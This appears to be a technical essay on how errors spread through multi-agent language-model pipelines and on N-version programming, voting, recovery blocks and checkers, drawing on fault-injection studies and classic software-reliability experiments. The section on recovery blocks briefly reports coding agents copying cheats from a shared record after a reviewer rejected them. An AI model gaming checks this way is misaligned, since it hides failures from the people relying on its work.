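Adding this inspector to pipelines with no injected fault lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 63.3% on Phi-4 and from 20.0% to 6.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. The two Qwen models showed no clear change. A builder who adds a reviewer should therefore also test it on runs where nothing is wrong.

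On three models, the inspector given the problem was about as accurate as a single call (81.7% against 83.3% for the single call, 77.5% against 81.7%, and 78.3% against 77.5%). It may have done so mostly by solving the problem again, in which case the earlier stages contributed little.

### How far this study applies

The models had about 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Bu and colleagues turned off the reasoning that some models can do before answering. A stronger model, or one allowed to reason first, might notice an inconsistent number more often. Bu and colleagues also injected only one type of fault, always with the same severity. They chose their statistical methods after seeing the average results for re-grounding. Only the re-grounding and blanking experiments were among the planned tests, so the results for inspectors, full history and the three-stage pipeline are exploratory.

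The re-grounded prompts were also flawed because they gave each stage the original problem but kept the strict version's statement that the stage didn't have it. This contradiction may have made re-grounding look less effective than it is.

Recovery also depends on the task. In a grid-navigation task, Qwen3-14B solved every problem without the fault but only 2.5% with it. Re-grounding all later stages raised that only to 22.5%. Accuracy usually fell much less on tasks with yes-or-no answers, partly because the fault was weaker in text without numbers.

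Finally, no widely used framework for building such systems is strict by default. AutoGen passes on the message history, and MetaGPT keeps a shared pool of messages and gives each agent the relevant ones. Some of these systems also pass on the original task. The strict figures therefore apply to pipelines that someone has deliberately made narrow, as a builder concerned with safety might well do.

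### How the shape of a network affects spread

Agents can also work in loops, around a central manager, or in a group where each agent reads the output of all the others. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three such systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They rewrote agents' instructions, altered messages in transit, or sent messages to the wrong place. Their robustness score is the percentage of tasks solved without the fault that are still solved with it, which is close to retention.

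The three systems were:

- MetaGPT, in which agents with different roles write software in sequence.
- Table-Critic, in which one agent answers questions about a table, another judges the answer, and a detected error sends it back for correction.
- Camel, in which two agents take turns as user and assistant. It has nothing to do with the CaMeL defence against prompt injection.

When Jia and colleagues replaced a plan with an impossible one, MetaGPT scored 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5, while Table-Critic stayed above 89% with both. When they gave an agent conflicting roles, MetaGPT scored 24% to 32%, Camel 61% to 70% and Table-Critic 79% to 91%. They conclude that loops limit the damage from many faults that make a linear sequence collapse.

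That is plausible, but the experiment alone can't show it. MetaGPT wrote programs, Table-Critic answered questions and Camel did simulated shopping, so the systems differed in their tasks as well as their structure. A faulty plan may matter more in programming than in reading a table. To isolate the effect of a loop, somebody would have to run the same task with and without one.

Other results depended on the type of fault. When an agent's message left out important information, MetaGPT still scored above 90%, compared with about 67% for Camel. Jia and colleagues credit MetaGPT's shared pool, where later agents could find the missing details. This is consistent with the finding that full history didn't help against a wrong value, because a missing detail may survive in an earlier message, but if the first message is wrong, the history repeats the mistake. MetaGPT also scored above 93% when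 Jia and colleagues duplicated or misdirected its messages, because ordinary code filtered them out before they reached a model.

A stronger model didn't always help. In one test, Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. The system scored 71% with DeepSeek-V3 and 6% with GPT-5, which followed the bad instruction more closely. The check relied heavily on one sentence in a prompt.

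Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how many agents repeated or relied on a false claim. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions and tracked its spread in six frameworks. In chains, the claim spread one agent at a time. In star-shaped networks, where every worker communicates through a central agent, it reached all the workers once the central agent accepted it. In groups where every agent reads all the others, it spread almost everywhere within three steps. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the six frameworks, even in some with a reviewer.

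How far the claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In LangGraph, the share of agents that Xie and colleagues call "infected" was 100% when the claim began with the central agent and 9.7% when it began with a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. These results are better evidence about structure than comparisons between frameworks, because only the starting point changed. They also agree with the result from the aircraft software, where the best place for a check was a signal that all the paths shared.

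Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those for infectious disease. Suppose each neighbour that already holds the claim has a probability β of passing it to an agent in one round, independently of the others. With m such neighbours, the agent's chance of adopting it in that round is

1 − (1 − β)^m

The fitted β was 0.92 for the chain and 0.37 for the group where everyone reads everyone else. In that group, one neighbour with the claim gives a 37% chance of adoption, but three give 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. A claim can therefore spread fast even if each connection is fairly weak. Agents dropped the claim at a fitted rate δ of at most 0.025 per round, so almost none corrected themselves.

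The paper derives a warning sign from this: early growth is likely if β × ρ is greater than δ. The *spectral radius* ρ measures how strongly the connections in a network feed back into one another. For five agents who all read each other, it is 4. The test is unsuitable for a strict pipeline, where messages only go forward. Such a pipeline has a spectral radius of 0, so the test would never give a warning, even though a single wrong value can still spoil most of the answers.

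Faults may also spread less in practice than they did in this experiment. Xie and colleagues put the notice into an agent's own instructions, which models are supposed to trust, and the agents may have had no other source to check it against. This could explain why reviewers failed here while Table-Critic's judge succeeded, since the judge could probably compare an answer with the table. The inspector experiments support that explanation but don't prove it.

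Huang and colleagues tested network shape across six systems and four tasks. Teams in which one agent directed two others that could talk to each other lost 5.5% of their performance when an agent was faulty, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two shapes. Together, these studies are fair evidence that shape matters, but they don't give one ranking that works for every task.

### The seventeen-fold error figure

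Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured whether changing how agents worked together helped or hurt, while keeping the tasks, tools and computing budget the same. They didn't inject faults. The current version covers 260 configurations, which combine one single-agent and four multi-agent arrangements with up to nine models on six sets of tasks.

Whether a team did better than a single agent depended mostly on whether the work could be done in separate parts. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator succeeded in 63.1% of cases on average, compared with 34.9% for one agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. Its members could look into regulation, news and company filings at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, agents working independently succeeded in 17.0% of cases, compared with 56.8% for one agent, a relative loss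 of 70.0%. All four kinds of team did worse than a single agent on this task. To make one object, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team divided the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. Only the crafting needed doing, and the other work used up the budget.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and that central coordination reduces this to 4.4-fold. A single agent already failed 43.2% of the planning tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have only 2.3 times as many failures. The 17.2-fold figure therefore can't mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes as one agent on these tasks.

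The large figures are *trace-level* estimates, which Kim and colleagues calculate from the tokens in each run's records to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. Their *task-level* factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. It varies more widely on individual tasks. The independent teams on the planning task failed 83.0% of the time, or 1.9 times as often as one agent, while the coordinated teams on financial analysis failed only 0.57 times as often.

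The factors also don't measure error propagation in the sense used for the pipelines above. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so one agent's mistake couldn't reach another agent. It could reach only the final output, because the last step joined the agents' results without comparing them. The statistical support is also weaker than for the study's other main findings. Kim and colleagues' summary gives a regression coefficient and a significance test for the disadvantage of teamwork on tasks with many tools and for its smaller benefit when a single agent already does well, but it gives only the ratios for amplification. The task-level factor is the relevant one for a builder who wants to know how many more tasks will fail.

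### Injecting faults into the infusion system

To test the redesigned infusion system, a builder could collect 200 notes for which it sets the right rate, then change the note reader's message in a different way for each series of runs. If the message loses the unit of weight, the conversion routine should reject it all 200 times. If the message contains the patient's weight from an earlier visit, with its unit, the rest of the system will calculate the wrong rate except in the few cases where rounding hides the difference. The results for each fault should stay separate, because an average over the two, which would be close to 50% here, depends entirely on how many of each the builder chose to inject.

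Retention also counts a rejected order and a wrong rate as the same loss, because neither is the right answer. These outcomes are very different for a pump, so the builder should count correct rates, rejected orders and wrong rates separately. Jia and colleagues similarly record whether a system reacted to a fault, whether it repaired the fault, and whether it finished the task. A change that turns wrong rates into rejections makes the system safer even if retention stays the same.

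The result also depends on the fault being in only one component. If engineers had tested Ariane 5 by shutting down the active inertial reference unit on the ground, the main computer would probably have switched to the standby unit as designed, and the system would have passed. In flight, the same input stopped both units. Injecting a fault into one component shows how the others respond when they are working correctly, but not whether they have the same fault.

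## Testing whether separately made versions fail together

Engineers can test whether two components share a fault by giving both the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. Most of the evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification. The programs all run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. Chen and Avižienis proposed the method in 1978 to protect against design faults, just as spare computers protect against random hardware faults. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a million.

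*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses of paired, separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the system that moves the slats and flaps disconnects if its two programs disagree by more than a set amount. In the railway signalling around Gothenburg, a disagreement turns the signals red. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against separate programs for its 777 because it thought they would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

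Cost also limited the method, since three programs cost about three times as much to write as one. Language models have made code much cheaper to write, so people have started to experiment with many versions again, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Whether using many versions makes a system more reliable depends on how often they fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

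Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently, which earlier studies had assumed or examined only in passing. Students at two American universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 true-or-false results. The students could consult any book but not each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, to avoid filtering the same faults out of all of them.

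Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the chosen level of confidence. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

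About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, some programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 degrees, and forgot that it can also be 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Having the same teacher or classroom doesn't explain these shared faults, because the ones found in a first analysis all involved programs from both universities.

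Counting shared faults is a poor way to measure how often programs fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers, but this fault made their programs fail together only eight times. Programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines these cases in detail.

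### The dispute with the method's advocates

Avižienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection was that the students had worked too casually and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. The critics pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one of the 82 faults removed before acceptance had an identical counterpart in another program. Knight and Leveson reply that nobody had measured how often those six programs failed together. Their own programs also failed much less often than those in two earlier UCLA experiments, although the UCLA test inputs may have been harder. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs also found dependent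 failures. It used a development process close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in the analysis.

Knight and Leveson also argue that the six UCLA programs barely differed in design. The programs' specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, partly because the system compared intermediate results as well as final ones, so every program had to calculate the same intermediate results. Comparing two versions of a pipeline after every stage creates the same problem. The comparisons can detect an error early, but they require both versions to divide the task in the same way, so both share any mistake in that division.

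The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic held that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make the same mistake at the same time. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority failed, even if their mistakes differed, because a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. The critic's definition suits a system with a safe state, such as railway signals that can turn red, but not an aircraft in flight.

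Knight and Leveson have the better case on independence, since their critics offered no measurement that contradicted theirs. Their result shows that nobody can calculate the reliability of an N-version system by multiplying the failure rates of its versions. They acknowledge that it comes from one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and that it does not show N-version programming is useless.

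### Whether voting still pays

Voting among separately developed versions can be worthwhile even if their failures are far from independent. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) compared three ordinary programs with one excellent program, assuming that a team could build either for the same money. Hatton argued that voting among the three would be more reliable, and cheaper in the long run when failures are expensive.

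The 27 student programs give some support. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that the average program failed on about 698 inputs in a million, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. However, part of this improvement came from outvoting one unusually bad program, which had caused about half of all the failures. Without that program, the improvement was 11-fold.

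Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst student programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The advantage fell to 7 times after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 times after 15, when very few failures remained. The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. Voting made the system only 2 to 5 times more reliable in the four test conditions where single programs failed least, compared with 12 and 64 times in the two conditions where they failed most. So a builder can't assume voting will help good programs as much as it helps mediocre ones.

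These are averages over every possible group of three, and some groups in the student experiment were less reliable than some single programs. A team usually builds only one system and doesn't know in advance whether its group is one of the less reliable ones. Voting may still be a reasonable precaution because it protects against relying on a single version that turns out to be unusually bad.

### Why independent programmers fail together

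*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together even if the programmers work completely independently. Of all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, some share θ(x) will fail on input x. This share is close to 0 for an easy input and larger for one that many programmers handle wrongly.

Now choose two of the programs at random. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x). Because the two choices are independent, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². To get the probability for an input that nobody has seen yet, average this over the inputs that occur in use, which gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and its definition is

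Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])²

Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. On almost any real task, two programs will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers have nothing in common.

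Suppose half of all possible programs fail on 1% of the inputs, and one in a thousand fails on the rest.

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Chance that one program fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| All | 100% | 0.00599 | 0.002501 |

If the two programs failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 0.00599², or about 36 in a million inputs. They actually fail together on about 2,501 in a million, 70 times as many, because a failure of the first program is evidence that the input is hard. The hard 1% of inputs accounts for 83% of the first program's failures, and the second program fails on half of those inputs. When the first program fails, the second therefore has about a 42% chance of failing too, compared with 0.6% if failures were independent.

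A second program still helps if either one can do the job, as when either of two channels can shut down a reactor. Such a system fails about 2,501 times in a million, compared with 5,990 for one program. Majority voting does much worse here. With three programs, the majority fails on input x with probability

3θ² − 2θ³

which is 0.5 when θ is 0.5, so voting doesn't help at all on the hard inputs. It lowers the total only from 5,990 to about 5,003. On an input that 70% of programs get wrong, the majority of three is wrong 78% of the time, and adding more versions makes this worse. Voting corrects the mistakes that a minority makes and reinforces the ones that most programs make.

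Eckhardt and Lee's result gives the direction of the effect but not its size, because estimating θ(x) would take a large collection of programs for the same task. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems need.

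### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from one population. A project can also require its teams to work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to two development methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

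P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard under one method also tend to be hard under the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, suppose method B is as reliable as method A, but a different 1% of the inputs are hard under it. The two versions then fail together about 11 times in a million, compared with 36 under independence and 2,501 when both come from method A.

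Real methods rarely complement each other so well. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 student programs. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted faults, but Littlewood and colleagues, who report both results in their 2001 review, call that case rather contrived. They conclude that nobody could justify, at the time, assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

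Using different methods also does not always reduce joint failures. If method B is much less reliable than method A, two programs from A may fail together less often than one from each. Majority voting can also fail more often than any single version. Suppose three separate groups each contain 1% of inputs. The first version fails only on groups 1 and 2, the second only on groups 2 and 3, and the third only on groups 1 and 3. Each version fails on 2% of inputs, but the majority fails on 3%, because two versions fail on every input in each group.

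### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the student experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used the original specification and 23 models in five agent systems, such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 programs on a million further inputs.

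Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence because one bad program failed 10,469 times, and its overlap with the others accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The excess is much larger within each language. Among the 17 Rust programs, for example, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

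In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That many matches are possible only if 16 programs had identical sets of failures. The programs in a matching pair often came from different agent systems or were written in different languages, so neither kind of variety was enough to prevent shared failures.

The most common cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three points. The smallest circle that contains the points can be much smaller. For instance, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program with this fault would incorrectly report that they don't fit inside a circle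 of radius 6. These programs passed the acceptance tests because most random inputs don't expose the mistake.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits another fault they found, where the specification didn't say which of two ways to measure an angle, and the two differ in borderline cases. It fits the circumcircle error less well, since the specification required a test of whether the points fit inside a circle and the programs tested something else.

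Ron and colleagues measured the benefit of voting by forming all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three deciding by majority vote. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But most of the improvement came from outvoting the one bad program, which caused 56% of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

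The share of systems that failed at all depends less on that one program. It fell from 44% for single programs to 32% for groups of three, a modest gain. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members shared the same mistake. A builder might have done as well by choosing a good agent, since none of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed. But finding that out took a million tests and a trusted reference program, and a new project may have neither.

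The study used only one specification, a well-known one that may have been in some of the models' training data. It also included only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so it can't show how much two programs from the same combination would differ.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested many more problems. They asked 12 models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model gave five solutions for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, and ran the rest on about 30 tests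 per problem.

They measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved. They calculated how reliable each group of versions would be if its members had the same failure rates but failed independently, then divided the group's actual improvement over its average member by the improvement it would have had with independent failures. For example, if single versions are fully correct 88% of the time, and voting raises this to 91% but would have raised it to 95% if failures were independent, voting achieved 3 of a possible 7 percentage points, or 0.43. The table gives this share and the reliability of the voting groups. Single versions had an average reliability of 0.88.

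| Versions in the group | Reliability, three versions | Share of possible gain | Reliability, five versions | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
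| All from one prompt style | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| From at least two prompt styles | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Voting achieved less than half of the possible gain overall, and only about a quarter when every version came from one model. Changing the prompt made little difference. This suggests that pipeline stages may also fail together if they all call one model and differ only in their instructions, although the three versions here each solved the whole problem instead of handling separate stages of it.

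The one-model groups were nevertheless more reliable than the mixed ones (0.92 against 0.90 with three versions) because of how the groups were formed. Strong models had more solutions left after the basic tests, and the number of possible groups rises steeply with the number of solutions. For example, a strong model with 10 solutions left can form 120 one-model groups of three, while a weak model with 4 left can form only 4. The strong model then supplies 97% of the one-model groups, but every mixed group contains at least one solution from the weak model. The one-model groups therefore start with better members, even though voting improves them less.

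A builder who can identify the best model may do better using it alone. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97 together, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. If the builder combines models, it helps to first measure how much their failures overlap. The pair with the least overlap, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, realised 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. Pairs with the most overlap were near the bottom of the ranking.

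Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs to find out why they had failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them failed for the same reason. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. In the student programs, too, the same misunderstanding had led to different patterns of failure.

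The exact shares may not apply to other work. None of the 12 models was among the most capable of 2026, and the study left out problems that most models found very easy or very hard. Contest problems are also unusually clear. Nogueira and colleagues expect even less independence in ordinary software, where specifications are vaguer, but they did not test this.

### When two models are both wrong

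For a system that compares answers, it also matters whether two failing versions give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models answered wrongly, it counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. The same tendency leads a model that grades other models' work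 to accept wrong answers it would have given itself.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after allowing for company and design. This need not conflict with the results from the contest problems, where the stronger models had less overlap in their failures, because the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail on the same tests, while Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions both models got wrong and measured whether their answers matched. Two strong models could fail together rarely and still give the same wrong answer when they do. That is the worst kind of joint failure for a vote or a comparison, because matching answers give no sign of an error.

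Two models are often wrong in the same way, but these figures don't establish that similar training is the cause. The comparison with random choice assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting, but question writers often include one that looks right. And if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is counted as an error.

### Shared difficulty or shared bias

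A more general objection is that the joint failures in these experiments reflect the tasks rather than the models. If some inputs are hard, versions will fail on them together whoever wrote them, as Eckhardt and Lee's result shows. The tests of independence used on the student programs, the coding agents and the contest problems all assume that every test case is equally difficult. Nogueira and colleagues, who acknowledge this, separated ordinary test cases from edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. They found more joint failures than independence would predict in both groups, but difficulty can still vary within each group.

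The student experiment supports the objection. The students shared no training data or weights, yet their programs failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. For the coding agents' programs, the ratio was less than four, although one bad program distorts that figure. There is no good evidence that models are more prone than people to failing together. Much of the excess in the model experiments probably comes from difficulty that any programmer would face.

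Groups from one model gained much less than mixed groups, even though both faced the same problems and tests. With three versions, each of the 12 models gained a larger share of the possible benefit when combined with other models than with more of its own solutions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this difference, so something specific to each model must add to the overlap in failures.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula can also describe this if θ refers to repeated runs of one model instead of to all possible programs. Suppose a model misreads a certain phrase on every run. Then θ is 1 for inputs that contain the phrase and 0 for all others. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, E[θ²] equals E[θ], and two runs fail together exactly as often as one run fails. If the model misreads the phrase on only one run in twenty, θ is 0.05 on those inputs, and a majority vote of three runs gets them wrong less than 1%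 of the time.

The vote depends on whether versions fail on the same input, not on why they do. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their students' programs. If half of the versions fail on 1% of inputs, the calculation above gives 2,501 joint failures in a million, whether the specification was confusing or the models learned the same mistake. A builder who assumed that versions fail independently would be equally wrong.

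What the builder should do next depends on why the versions fail together. If one model tends to make a mistake, a different model may avoid it. If the specification is ambiguous, every model may misread it, and rewriting it is likely to help more than adding versions. The circumcircle mistake appeared across several agent systems, so adding another might not have helped. A few tests with three points almost in a line would have exposed it. Knight and Leveson recommend a similar approach from hardware, where engineers look for ways components can fail together and change the design to prevent them.

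### Testing two readers of the same note

The builder of the infusion system could apply this test to its weakest component, the note reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two different models each read the weight from the same 1,000 real notes, whose correct weights are known. Reader A is wrong on 30 notes and reader B on 40. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 30 × 40 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 notes, but both are wrong on 18.

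The builder can repeat the calculation within groups of similar notes to see how much of the excess comes from shared difficulty. Suppose 100 of the notes record two weights from different dates. Reader A is wrong on 27 of these and reader B on 36, and all 18 joint failures are among them. If the readers failed independently within this group, we would expect 27 × 36 ÷ 100, or about 9.7, joint failures, and the other 900 notes would add almost none. Notes with two weights therefore explain about half of the excess. The gap between 9.7 and 18 is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of these notes may be harder than others, or the two models may share a tendency, such as taking the first weight they find.

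The builder should also check whether the wrong answers match. Suppose the readers give the same wrong weight on 15 of the 18 notes and different wrong weights on the other 3. A system that accepts a weight only when both readers agree would let 15 wrong weights through, compared with 30 for reader A alone. It would send 37 notes to a person: those 3 and the 34 that only one reader got wrong. Halving the number of wrong weights may well justify the second reader, but a builder who had assumed that the readers fail independently would have expected at most 1.2 wrong weights to get through. Safety engineers account for shared failures in their calculations with a *beta factor*, the fraction of failures that they assume will affect every channel at once.

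## Adding checks and votes between stages

Having two readers process the same note and comparing their results doubles the work, and still misses any mistake both make in the same way. A *checker*, a component that accepts or rejects another component's output, can sometimes avoid both problems, because confirming an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, finding the two factors of 8,633 takes some work, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them is easy.

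### Recovery blocks

In 1975, Brian Randell described the *recovery block*, a way to organise software around such a check. It contains an *acceptance test* and two or more versions of a program in order of preference. The system saves its state, runs the preferred version and carries on if the result passes the test. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and runs the next version. If no version passes, the block reports a failure to the program that called it, which may have alternatives of its own.

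Suppose the program sorts a list of numbers. The acceptance test could confirm that no number is smaller than the one before it and that the sum hasn't changed. This test takes a few lines of code, far fewer than a fast sorting program, so a reviewer can check it thoroughly. But if a faulty program turned 8, 2, 5 into 3, 4, 8, the test would accept the result, because the numbers are in order and still add up to 15.

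Unlike N-version programming, a recovery block doesn't need its versions to agree, and it usually runs only one of them. But it depends heavily on the acceptance test. If whoever wrote the test misunderstood the task in the same way as the programmers, wrong results will pass.

The redesigned infusion system already has most of a recovery block. Ordinary code tests whether the words returned by the note reader occur in the note and include a unit. If they fail the test, a different model could read the note, and if its output also fails, a person could read it. This must all happen before a rate reaches the pump, because nobody can restore the state of a patient who has already received the drug.

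Restoring the state also matters between model calls, where most of the state is the context. If software asks the model to correct itself in the same conversation, the rejected answer stays in the context for the next call. Vaid's coding agents copied cheats from a shared record even after a reviewer had rejected those cheats. A new call that receives only the original note is the closest equivalent to Randell's saved state.

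### A simple controller behind a complex one

A moving machine can't always wait for a result and then try again. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex for such systems. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers understand it well enough to verify it. A small switching program monitors the machine and hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't bring it to safety.

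Suppose a wind turbine must never exceed 20 revolutions per minute (rpm). Its brake takes four seconds to act, during which the speed can rise by at most 0.5 rpm per second. The switch must therefore trigger the brake by the time the speed reaches 18 rpm. The turbine will then stay within its limit whatever faults the complex controller contains, even if that controller is a trained model that nobody fully understands. This assumes that the speed reading is right and that partitioning prevents the complex controller from disabling the switch.

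Recovery blocks and Simplex both need a checker that is simpler than the component it checks and doesn't share its faults. A short program can check a speed against a limit, but it can't check whether a model has understood a clinician's free text, so builders often use more model calls to vote on an answer or review it.

### One million steps with a single model

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that votes can contain errors within one model. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution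 had begun to fail beyond five or six disks.

MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns the move and the resulting positions, which ordinary software inserts into the next prompt.

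This is a strict pipeline with more than a million stages, yet it avoids the decomposition tax that Bu and colleagues measured. Their stages lost parts of a word problem when condensing it. In Towers of Hanoi, the next call needs only the disk positions and the previous move, so a short message can carry everything. The short message also keeps a million earlier moves out of the context, where they might confuse the model.

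At each step, the software repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new positions match. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues call these signs *red flags* because both often accompanied confused reasoning in early tests.

MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. Among the proprietary models the researchers tested, o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but they estimated that gpt-4.1-mini would complete the task at the lowest cost. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but they found the service that ran it less reliable. MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

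### How the vote works

Suppose each counted reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair of sequences, which gives

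P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

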